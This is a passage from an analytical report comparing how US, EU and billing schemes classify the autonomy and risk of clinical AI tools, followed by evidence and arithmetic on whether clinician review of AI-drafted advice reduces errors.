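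IMDRF did not intend the grid as a regulatory classification, and each country keeps its own device classes. IMDRF (2025) builds on the grid in a longer document about the software features that affect risk. US regulators still refer developers to the 2014 version.

### US decision support that is not a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts with an earlier question, which is whether the software is a medical device at all. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria:

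1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
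4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

All four criteria depend on what the developer intends the software to do, much as a driving automation level depends on what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. The fourth comes closest to a rule about supervision because it requires that a professional be able to check the recommendation, though busy clinicians may not do so.

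The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, users and patient population, and identifying the information it uses. It also recommends that they explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and that the output show any gaps in the patient's data. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the algorithm is, so a language model is not disqualified just because nobody can trace its calculations.

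The guidance describes two programs, one for cancer and one for depression, that each search a database of clinical studies and give a doctor a ranked list of treatments. The cancer program also supplies the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it can avoid regulation as a device. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. By the same reasoning, a drafting tool that gave no sources for its reply would probably be a device, while one that linked each recommendation to the patient's record and a guideline might not be.

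Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption either. The FDA reasons that professionals with little time cannot review the basis of a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid device rules, but the FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is also a device, even if a doctor makes every decision that follows.

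The first criterion could surprise chatbot developers. The FDA counts a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. A drafting tool that interpreted a patient's phone photo of a rash would lose the exemption, even though a clinician would still approve the reply. Software that analyses sound can lose it too, since the FDA lists software that diagnoses bronchitis from a recorded cough as a device.

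The 2026 guidance is more lenient about the third criterion. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that software previously had to offer a list of treatments to stay outside device regulation. The FDA still holds that a program giving one specific answer fails the criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The change helps drafting tools, because a reply to a patient usually recommends one course of action. It also removes a small safeguard, since a clinician choosing from a list must at least compare the options.

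### Why software for patients falls outside the exemption

The third and fourth criteria refer to a "health care professional", a term the FDA defines as someone with a licence, registration or certificate to administer care. Nurses, pharmacists and psychologists qualify, but patients and family members do not. The FDA concludes that decision support software for patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood sugar and planned exercise.

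The statute's wording settles the point, but the rule also makes sense. The exemption is based on the assumption that the reader can catch a bad recommendation, which laypeople often cannot do. US law therefore supports the argument that advice to a layperson can work as a decision, at least in that it treats such advice differently from advice to a doctor.

However, the FDA does not actively regulate every device. It leaves some low-risk software alone under other policies, including one on general wellness products. Those policies are less tidy than the four criteria. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. The decision-support guidance it reissued three weeks later still lists the withdrawn document among the policies for patient software.

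A developer can also avoid device status by not claiming a medical purpose. The FDA says that activity monitors are not devices if nobody intends or markets them for a medical purpose. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could similarly argue that it sells a writing and search assistant, even though many users ask about symptoms. The maker of a dedicated symptom chatbot cannot argue this, so the two products could give the same answer to the same question and have different legal status.

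### A proposed scale for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with a scale that looks more like the driving levels. As Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes it, one axis sorts each function of the software into four kinds of activity:

- non-directive, such as a risk score for a future heart attack
- action-directing, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care
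- action-taking with a professional's supervision
- fully autonomous

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. The FDA's grid resembles IMDRF's but adds supervision. It doesn't specify what the supervisor does, so a pharmacist who approves each renewal and one who answers only when called could both count as supervising.

The discussion paper deals with conversation more directly than the older rules do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA regards directiveness as a matter of degree. Advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

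A chatbot can also move along the scale during a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's concern that a tool might begin with general information and grow more directive. If so, a test of isolated questions could place the chatbot too low. The FDA also asks how to treat tools that tell patients where to seek care, because sending too many or too few people to hospital can cause harm.

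The FDA is considering an evaluation inspired by how doctors qualify. Developers would test the software's knowledge, safety and communication against benchmarks, then confirm the results with real patient inputs, expert review or clinical studies. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitored it closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it.

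FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the discussion paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington, in its *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out two large gaps. The paper doesn't help a developer determine whether a chatbot is a device, and it doesn't relate the new grid to the legal classes for devices, which run from I (low risk) to III (high risk). The comment period closed in October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

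### Who draws the conclusion: the billing classes

US doctors bill insurers with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. *CPT Appendix S* sorts clinical software into three classes by what it produces and the role that output plays in care. The AMA's CPT panel accepted the appendix's current wording in May 2026.

**Assistive** software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a new measure or drawing a conclusion. A doctor or other qualified professional has to interpret the data.

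**Augmentative** software derives a measure, such as a risk score or a disease category, that differs in kind from its input. A sum or average of the data doesn't qualify. The software doesn't interpret the measure.

**Autonomous** software derives measures and interprets them without a professional's involvement at the time. It has three levels:

- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a professional decides whether to accept it.
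- **Level II:** the software is about to carry out its recommendation, but a professional has a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for example after an alert.
- **Level III:** the software starts the treatment or test, which continues unless a professional intervenes. Professionals review its performance, typically over several interventions.

The AMA calls software autonomous if it reaches a conclusion by itself, even at Level I, where nothing happens to the patient until a professional agrees. Most of the research scales would put Level I near the bottom. Level II is close to Sheridan and Verplank's sixth level, at which the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time. At Level III, the software acts independently and its actions are audited later.

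The revision strengthened the professional's role at Level III, the highest level. The earlier wording, in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, required a doctor to act only to contest what the software had started. The new version adds a duty to oversee and review the software's performance. This makes Level III easier to reconcile with medical responsibility, although the AMA doesn't say how often reviews should happen or how many cases they should cover.

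The line between assistive and augmentative software is still hard to draw. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that applicants and reviewers had struggled to separate the two, which was one reason for the revision. But the new text allows assistive outputs to use phrases such as "risk for" and lists risk scores as augmentative outputs. Applicants and reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a program that reports a "high risk for falls" has derived a category.

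The scheme is in regular use, unlike most of the research scales. When the panel first considered it in 2021, the code set had one code for AI. The panel has since accepted 43 classified codes, for code years 2021 to 2028, in fields including cardiology, eye care and insulin dosing. Most AI services receive temporary codes, which let the AMA collect data on a service before it has strong clinical evidence. A code therefore doesn't show that the software works well, and an "autonomous" code doesn't authorise anyone to use it without supervision.

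### What autonomy looks like among approved devices

Lyell, Coiera and colleagues examined the autonomy of real products in *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021). They searched for machine-learning devices that clinicians used in their work and that the FDA had approved by February 2020. They found 59 approvals for 49 devices and sorted the devices by what was left for the clinician to do.

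| Class | Devices | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | 23 | Supports a decision, such as a diagnosis, that the clinician makes |
| Autonomous information | 12 | Supplies information by itself, such as how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat |
| Autonomous decisions | 14 | Makes a decision within a task, such as which scans a radiologist should read first |

The software in the largest group left the important decisions to clinicians, but the FDA still regulated all of it, so having a doctor in charge does not guarantee exemption. The "autonomous decisions" were narrower than they sound. For example, a program that moves a suspected stroke to the top of the queue only changes the order in which scans are read, and the radiologist still decides whether the patient has had a stroke.

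Lyell and colleagues also classified the devices by the four functions from Parasuraman and colleagues. The most advanced function automated was selecting a decision in 29 devices and analysing information in 14. Since only 14 devices in the whole sample made autonomous decisions, at least 15 of the 29 must have proposed a decision for someone else to confirm or reject.

The study is old by the standards of AI and excluded devices for patients, so it is better evidence of how regulators handled image-reading tools and similar software than of how they would handle a chatbot.

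### European device classes and human oversight

Under Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. According to Greenlight Guru's *SaMD classification*, most medical device software ends up in Class IIa or above.

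Rule 11 does not specify who makes the decision, so it has no equivalent of the American exemption for professionals who can check the reasoning. Official EU guidance (MDCG 2019-11) gives an indicative conversion from IMDRF's grid to EU device classes. Treating or diagnosing a critical condition maps to Class III, and treating or diagnosing a serious condition, or driving the management of a critical one, to Class IIb. The other six cells map to Class IIa.

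The class also affects how the EU's AI Act treats a device. A medical device that uses AI is "high-risk" under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it, which for software means Class IIa and above. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* says this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices. Osborne Clarke explains that under an amendment the European Commission proposed in December 2025, the high-risk requirements would not apply directly to these devices. The agreement EU lawmakers reached on other amendments in May 2026 kept medical devices in the high-risk group.

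Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Autonomy therefore affects how a developer meets this duty, but not whether a medical device is high-risk.

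Under the EU AI Act, the organisation that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require those people to approve each output, so a hospital could comply through prior review, takeover on request or later audit if the method suited the risk. The duty fits a symptom chatbot less well, because a patient who uses one privately is not a "deployer" under the Act and has no duty to oversee it. The company behind the chatbot cannot satisfy Article 14 by relying on the patient's oversight, and will have to find someone else to oversee it or build the controls into the product.

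These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on a separate list of uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, must comply from 2 December 2027. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

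The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies have published one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Until they finish, developers have Article 14 but no official standard for showing that their oversight is adequate.

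### Laws that cap autonomy

Some laws limit what software may do, regardless of evidence that it is safe. The best-known example is the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Illinois passed in August 2025. Under the Act, only a licensed professional may provide therapy. The professional may use AI for administrative work and supporting tasks such as preparing notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

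Illinois permits what Stade and colleagues called the assistive stage and part of the collaborative stage, but bans the fully autonomous stage. The ban is simple to state and applies even to a therapy chatbot that performs well in a trial. Its weak point is the definition of therapy. The Act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a developer might avoid the ban by changing a chatbot's advertising but not its conversations. Users who take a "wellness companion" for a therapist would then get less protection than legislators intended.

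Since January 2025, health insurers in California may use algorithms when they review requests for care, but only a licensed professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary. The law does not place this limit on approvals.

The FDA has not set a cap of this kind for therapy software. At a meeting of its advisers in November 2025, according to Mondaq, the agency stressed the need for separate guidance on systems that a clinician supervises and systems that diagnose or treat patients without supervision. Utah has moved in the opposite direction from Illinois by waiving some of its rules so that an AI agent can renew prescriptions.

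### Placing the four systems

The table assumes that each developer claims a medical purpose for its product. The EU row follows the indicative conversion from IMDRF's grid.

| Scheme | Drafting tool | Symptom chatbot | Therapy chatbot | Prescription agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF category | I or II if it informs the clinician | III if it covers critical conditions | IV if patients with a serious condition use it alone | II to IV, depending on the condition |
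| US decision-support exemption | Possible, if it analyses no images and shows its basis | No, because patients use it | No, because patients use it | No, because it acts instead of advising |
| FDA's proposed activity scale | Non-directive or action-directing | Mostly action-directing | Fully autonomous without a professional | Action-taking with supervision, or fully autonomous |
| AMA billing class | Assistive if it only presents data; autonomous I if it derives measures and recommends treatment | None fits without a professional | None fits without a professional | Autonomous II with a chance to stop each renewal; III with later review |
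| EU device class | IIa | IIb | III | IIa to III |
| Illinois therapy law | Allowed if a therapist approves each draft | Not therapy | Prohibited | Not therapy |

The schemes would classify the drafting tool very differently, even if a clinician approved every message. In the United States, it might escape device regulation altogether because a clinician can check its work. In the EU, it would be a high-risk AI system. The AMA would call it autonomous if it derived a risk score and recommended a treatment.

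A tool with little autonomy can carry a high risk. The stroke alarm that Festor and colleagues put at Level 1 guides urgent care for a critical condition, so it is in IMDRF's Category III and cannot qualify for the US exemption. An agent that renewed prescriptions for a hay fever spray without asking anyone would have far more autonomy but would only be in IMDRF's Category II. For billing, it would be Autonomous III if a doctor reviewed its work afterwards. If it renewed blood thinners instead, its IMDRF category could rise to IV while its billing class stayed the same.

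The meaning of the numeral III therefore varies even more across official documents than that of "Level 3" does across research papers. III is the IMDRF's second-highest category, the highest risk class for devices in both the United States and the EU, and the AMA's highest level of autonomy, which can apply even when the condition is mild.

None of these schemes reproduces the SAE levels, mainly because none has a class for SAE's fallback. The AMA comes closest. Its Levels II and III give a professional a chance to intervene, but the software continues if the professional does nothing, whereas at SAE's Level 3 the system alerts the driver to take over because it cannot continue safely. A hospital could look up a therapy chatbot's device class and still not know whether the chatbot would call anyone when a patient mentioned suicide, or whether someone would be there to answer.

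## Human review before advice takes effect

At the lower tiers of most clinical scales, a clinician approves or edits each output before it takes effect, as with the drafting tool. Adding a clinician can make a system safer, but it can also make the results worse, because a reviewer who corrects some errors may introduce others.

### Why a draft can wait

Driving has no close counterpart to prior review because a steering command, unlike a message, cannot be delayed for approval. The nearest case is a driverless car that stops in front of an empty bag, and it can wait for a remote assistant only because it has stopped.

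A Level 2 car keeps moving when its driver stops paying attention, but a chatbot's draft that needs a clinician's approval doesn't reach the patient until the clinician acts. Inaction may therefore harm the patient through delay, but not through an error in the draft. The main danger of prior review is that a clinician will approve a draft without checking it.

Delay matters more for treatments that need frequent adjustment. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it in the standard way. The trial compared two ways of delivering care, so it doesn't show how much of the delay would return if the AI's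 adjustments needed quick approval.

A live conversation is harder to hold for review than a single message. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one solution that Google researchers tested. Their system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE that asks about symptoms and history but gives no personal medical advice. A second program checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary before the patient sees it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps, and a doctor decides whether to send the message.

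The symptom chatbot could work the same way, with a delay between the questions and the answer, but the therapy chatbot could not, because its conversation is the treatment. Vedadi and colleagues mention a faster arrangement at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. Every conversation needs a doctor, so the number of available doctors limits how many patients can use it.

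### What the reviewer needs

A clinician's signature shows that she approved a draft, but she can check it properly only if she has enough time, access to the underlying record, the competence to judge the advice and the freedom to refuse it.

Reviewing a chatbot's work can take substantial time. Doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's cases needed about 60% of the time that doctors in an earlier study had spent on full text consultations. They also found the work demanding, perhaps because g-AMIE wrote longer notes than human clinicians did. Pilots of drafted replies in real clinical use show a similar problem. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them and did not consistently save time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 146,000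 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. If a hospital does save time with a drafting tool, the reason may therefore be that clinicians check the drafts less carefully.

The reviewer needs the record because a draft can be wrong because of what it leaves out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models and clinical AI tools on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A clinician who reads only the draft has little chance of noticing an omission, since an incomplete answer can look complete. In one of g-AMIE's cases, the note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Google's review screen shows the full conversation beside the note,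 so the doctor can at least compare them.

A reviewer's competence depends on the question as well as on their licence. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, and trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. A family doctor might review advice on a sore throat very well but advice on a rare kidney disease poorly. Permission to review drafts should therefore depend on the subject, just as a driving feature has operating limits.

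A doctor's freedom to reject a chatbot's advice depends partly on the software. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's cases could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. In interviews, they said they had too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors might have decided differently with more options. In a real clinic, rejecting the advice also requires someone with time to see the patient instead.

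### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. Two kinds of error remain after review, the machine's errors that she missed and the new ones she introduced:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore helps only if the reviewer corrects more drafts than she spoils, that is, if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. Suppose she corrects 40% of errors (d = 0.40) and spoils 3% of correct drafts (f = 0.03). The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts at three error rates (e).

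| Machine's error rate | Wrong drafts | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 14.4% |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | about 28 | about 7% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | about 28 | 5.85% |

The same reviewer, working just as carefully, can improve the output of a poor tool and worsen that of a good one, because a better tool leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct drafts to spoil. Her review reduces the total number of errors only when the tool's error rate, e, is above f ÷ (d + f), where d is the share of errors she corrects and f is the share of correct drafts she spoils. Here that threshold is about 7%.

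The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but both may change as the machine improves. Clinicians who have come to trust a tool may check it less, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. If *d* fell from 0.4 to 0.2, review would raise the 5% error rate to 6.85%. But a trusting reviewer also changes fewer correct drafts. If *f* also fell, to 0.01, the error rate would be 4.95%, almost the same as without review.

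A hospital could estimate both quantities for its own drafting tool. It could put known errors into some practice drafts and count how many the clinicians correct, then have independent doctors compare real drafts before and after editing. Counting edits alone would not be enough, since a clinician can shorten a draft and soften its tone but leave a wrong dose in place.

### How people respond to wrong advice

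The most direct evidence on the drafting tool comes from an experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025, in which primary care doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, so *d* was about one third. If the tool errs in 5% of drafts, a reviewer with that detection rate does more good than harm only if she spoils fewer than about 1 in 57 correct drafts. If it errs in 20%, the limit is about 1 in 12.

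Training does not fully protect reviewers from wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

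These doctors still resisted much of the bad advice. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they would have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Not all of those correct diagnoses came from catching an error, because consulting the recommendations was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Both groups had access to it, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice, not whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

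Experience helps reviewers catch wrong advice, at least in reading images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct in 19.8% of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8% and the very experienced in 45.5%.

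The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the study. Applying the formula to these results gives a rough error rate of about 38% after review by inexperienced radiologists and about 29% after review by very experienced ones, so even the best readers hardly improved on the suggestions. However, the categories are partly a matter of judgement, and real software would not make its errors in the pattern that the researchers chose.

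Not all the evidence suggests that doctors copy chatbots. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who had not, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. It doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake, because the notes would also look the same if the doctors had ignored the assessments.

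A natural remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations, and US law assumes that professionals can use the basis of a recommendation to check it. The evidence that explanations help is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the clinician can look up, such as a test result in the patient's record.

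### Humans and AI compared with either alone

Experiments with planted errors show how people handle bad advice, but a hospital also needs to know how well a human and an AI perform together when the advice is an ordinary mix of good and bad. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles reviewing advice before it takes effect.

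Results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when humans were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

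Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the split. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, so *e* in the formula was 27%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, four points below the AI alone. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. The bird classifiers must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, while the people judging hotel reviews must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

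Results for combinations also depended on the type of task. They were negative when people had to choose among fixed options (−0.27) and positive when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19), though the positive result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The drafting tool involves both kinds of task, because the reviewer improves a text and also decides whether its medical advice is right. She could easily improve the text without making a better decision about the advice.

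Critics have questioned how far this result extends. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyses the same 74 papers, attributes the result to experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. A clinician who uses one tool for a year and sees how her patients fare could learn when it is unreliable, but many clinicians who answer messages never find out whether the advice was right.

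Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer results. They used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (average effect 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.35). The researchers made only small checks of the agents' work, and the studies varied widely, so these averages are a weak guide to any particular clinic.

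Results in medicine are similar. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which AI improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI seldom outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, which is compatible with their greater tendency to accept errors, because deferring to a machine helps when it is usually right. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first made their own judgement. That counts against the common-sense protection of asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the draft.

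*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses two studies covering six clinical settings and 8,723 readings, each of one case by one clinician. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. Many trials compare clinicians using AI with unaided clinicians, and by that comparison all six settings would have counted as successes.

Trials with language models look similar. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to a model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Wu and colleagues later tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, with 101 US doctors, who each wrote plans for six cases. Access to AI improved the doctors'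 plans, but leading models working alone still wrote better ones. The doctors who used it averaged fewer than two rounds of messages and left out many of its appropriate suggestions.

The doctors and GPT-5.4 also made different errors. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added every suggestion the model made in the conversation to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either did separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, nevertheless call the evidence on such collaboration preliminary and highly uncertain, and recommend trials in real clinical work.

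### AMIE under a doctor's sign-off

Most of these experiments gave a clinician an AI adviser. The g-AMIE study is closer to prior review, because the AI interviewed the patient and drafted a message, and a doctor had to authorise the advice. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario was handled separately by g-AMIE, a primary care doctor with little experience, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, none of which could give advice during the interview. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing who had written them, and another group of doctors rated the results.

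g-AMIE's work was the best of the three. Its first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the doctors. After review, the raters approved of the overall quality of 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, 43.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases and 35% of the doctors' cases. The human groups had no training in this unusual kind of interview, so the study probably understates their ability.

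Reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 scenarios (6.7%) and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). The formula predicts harm in this situation, where the machine is fairly accurate and the reviewer makes more diagnoses worse than better. Edits to the human groups' notes tended to improve the diagnoses, as the formula would also predict for less accurate work.

Another explanation, from Vedadi and colleagues, is that some of the apparent damage could be a disagreement about style. The reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, and they may have been writing for a different reader from the one the raters imagined. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up and often added urgent referrals or missing tests, but independent raters found no significant improvement in the quality of care after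 the edits. The study used a model from early 2025, and a better one would give reviewers even less to correct.

### Two readings of the evidence

According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that human review is a weak safeguard that will do more harm as models improve. They expect that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it will also outperform doctors who use AI. They cite algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. Their precedent is chess, where people working with computers were once stronger than computers alone but had fallen behind by 2017.

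The chess comparison is limited because a chess program has complete information about the position, while a clinical system may lack details that a patient left out. Emanuel and colleagues also concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their argument still fits the experimental averages better than the assumption that human review always helps.

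The other reading is that average accuracy is the wrong measure. A reviewer who stops one fatal dose but makes a harmless phrase worse in ten messages saves a life, even though she lowers average accuracy. To include severity in the formula, let *H* be the average harm of the errors she corrects and *h* the average harm of those she introduces. Review reduces harm if e·d·H is greater than (1 − e)·f·h. In the example with a 5% error rate, review increases the number of errors, but it still reduces harm if the corrected errors are on average more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the new ones.

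Nobody has shown that reviewers are this selective, and small studies would be unlikely to detect it. If a drafting tool made a fatal error once in 1,000 drafts, a study with 60 scenarios would have a 94% chance of including no such error. Severe errors may be more common than that. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of their test cases, depending on the model. Most of these errors were omissions, so a reviewer would have to think of the missing item herself.

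The best support for the second reading is that people and machines tend to fail on different cases. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports research on written cases in which human professionals and AI could make up for each other's failures. That benefit came from combining independent diagnoses, and a reviewer who starts from the machine's draft may not judge the case independently. Another model could also do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work, but only when a strong model did the final review.

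Another argument for review, though a weaker one, is that it helps clinicians keep their skills. A clinician who stops making a kind of decision will eventually be unable to check it. But approving drafts may not be enough practice. Medical Economics mentions a loss of skill among endoscopists after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy, even though they still performed the examinations themselves. If the same happens to people who review drafts, *d* will fall over the years even if the software never changes. A clinic could reduce the risk by having clinicians answer some messages without a draft. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues does not establish how working with AI affects skills in the long run.

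Review also establishes who is responsible for the advice. When a doctor signs a message, the patient knows whom to ask about it, and a court or licensing board knows whose decision it was. Bagci (2026), in *Beyond autonomy*, counts accountability among the things only people can provide. Review has this benefit even if the doctor doesn't improve the draft. But if the hospital gives her 20 seconds per message, it can be unfair to hold her responsible for errors she had no real chance to find. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely measured them.

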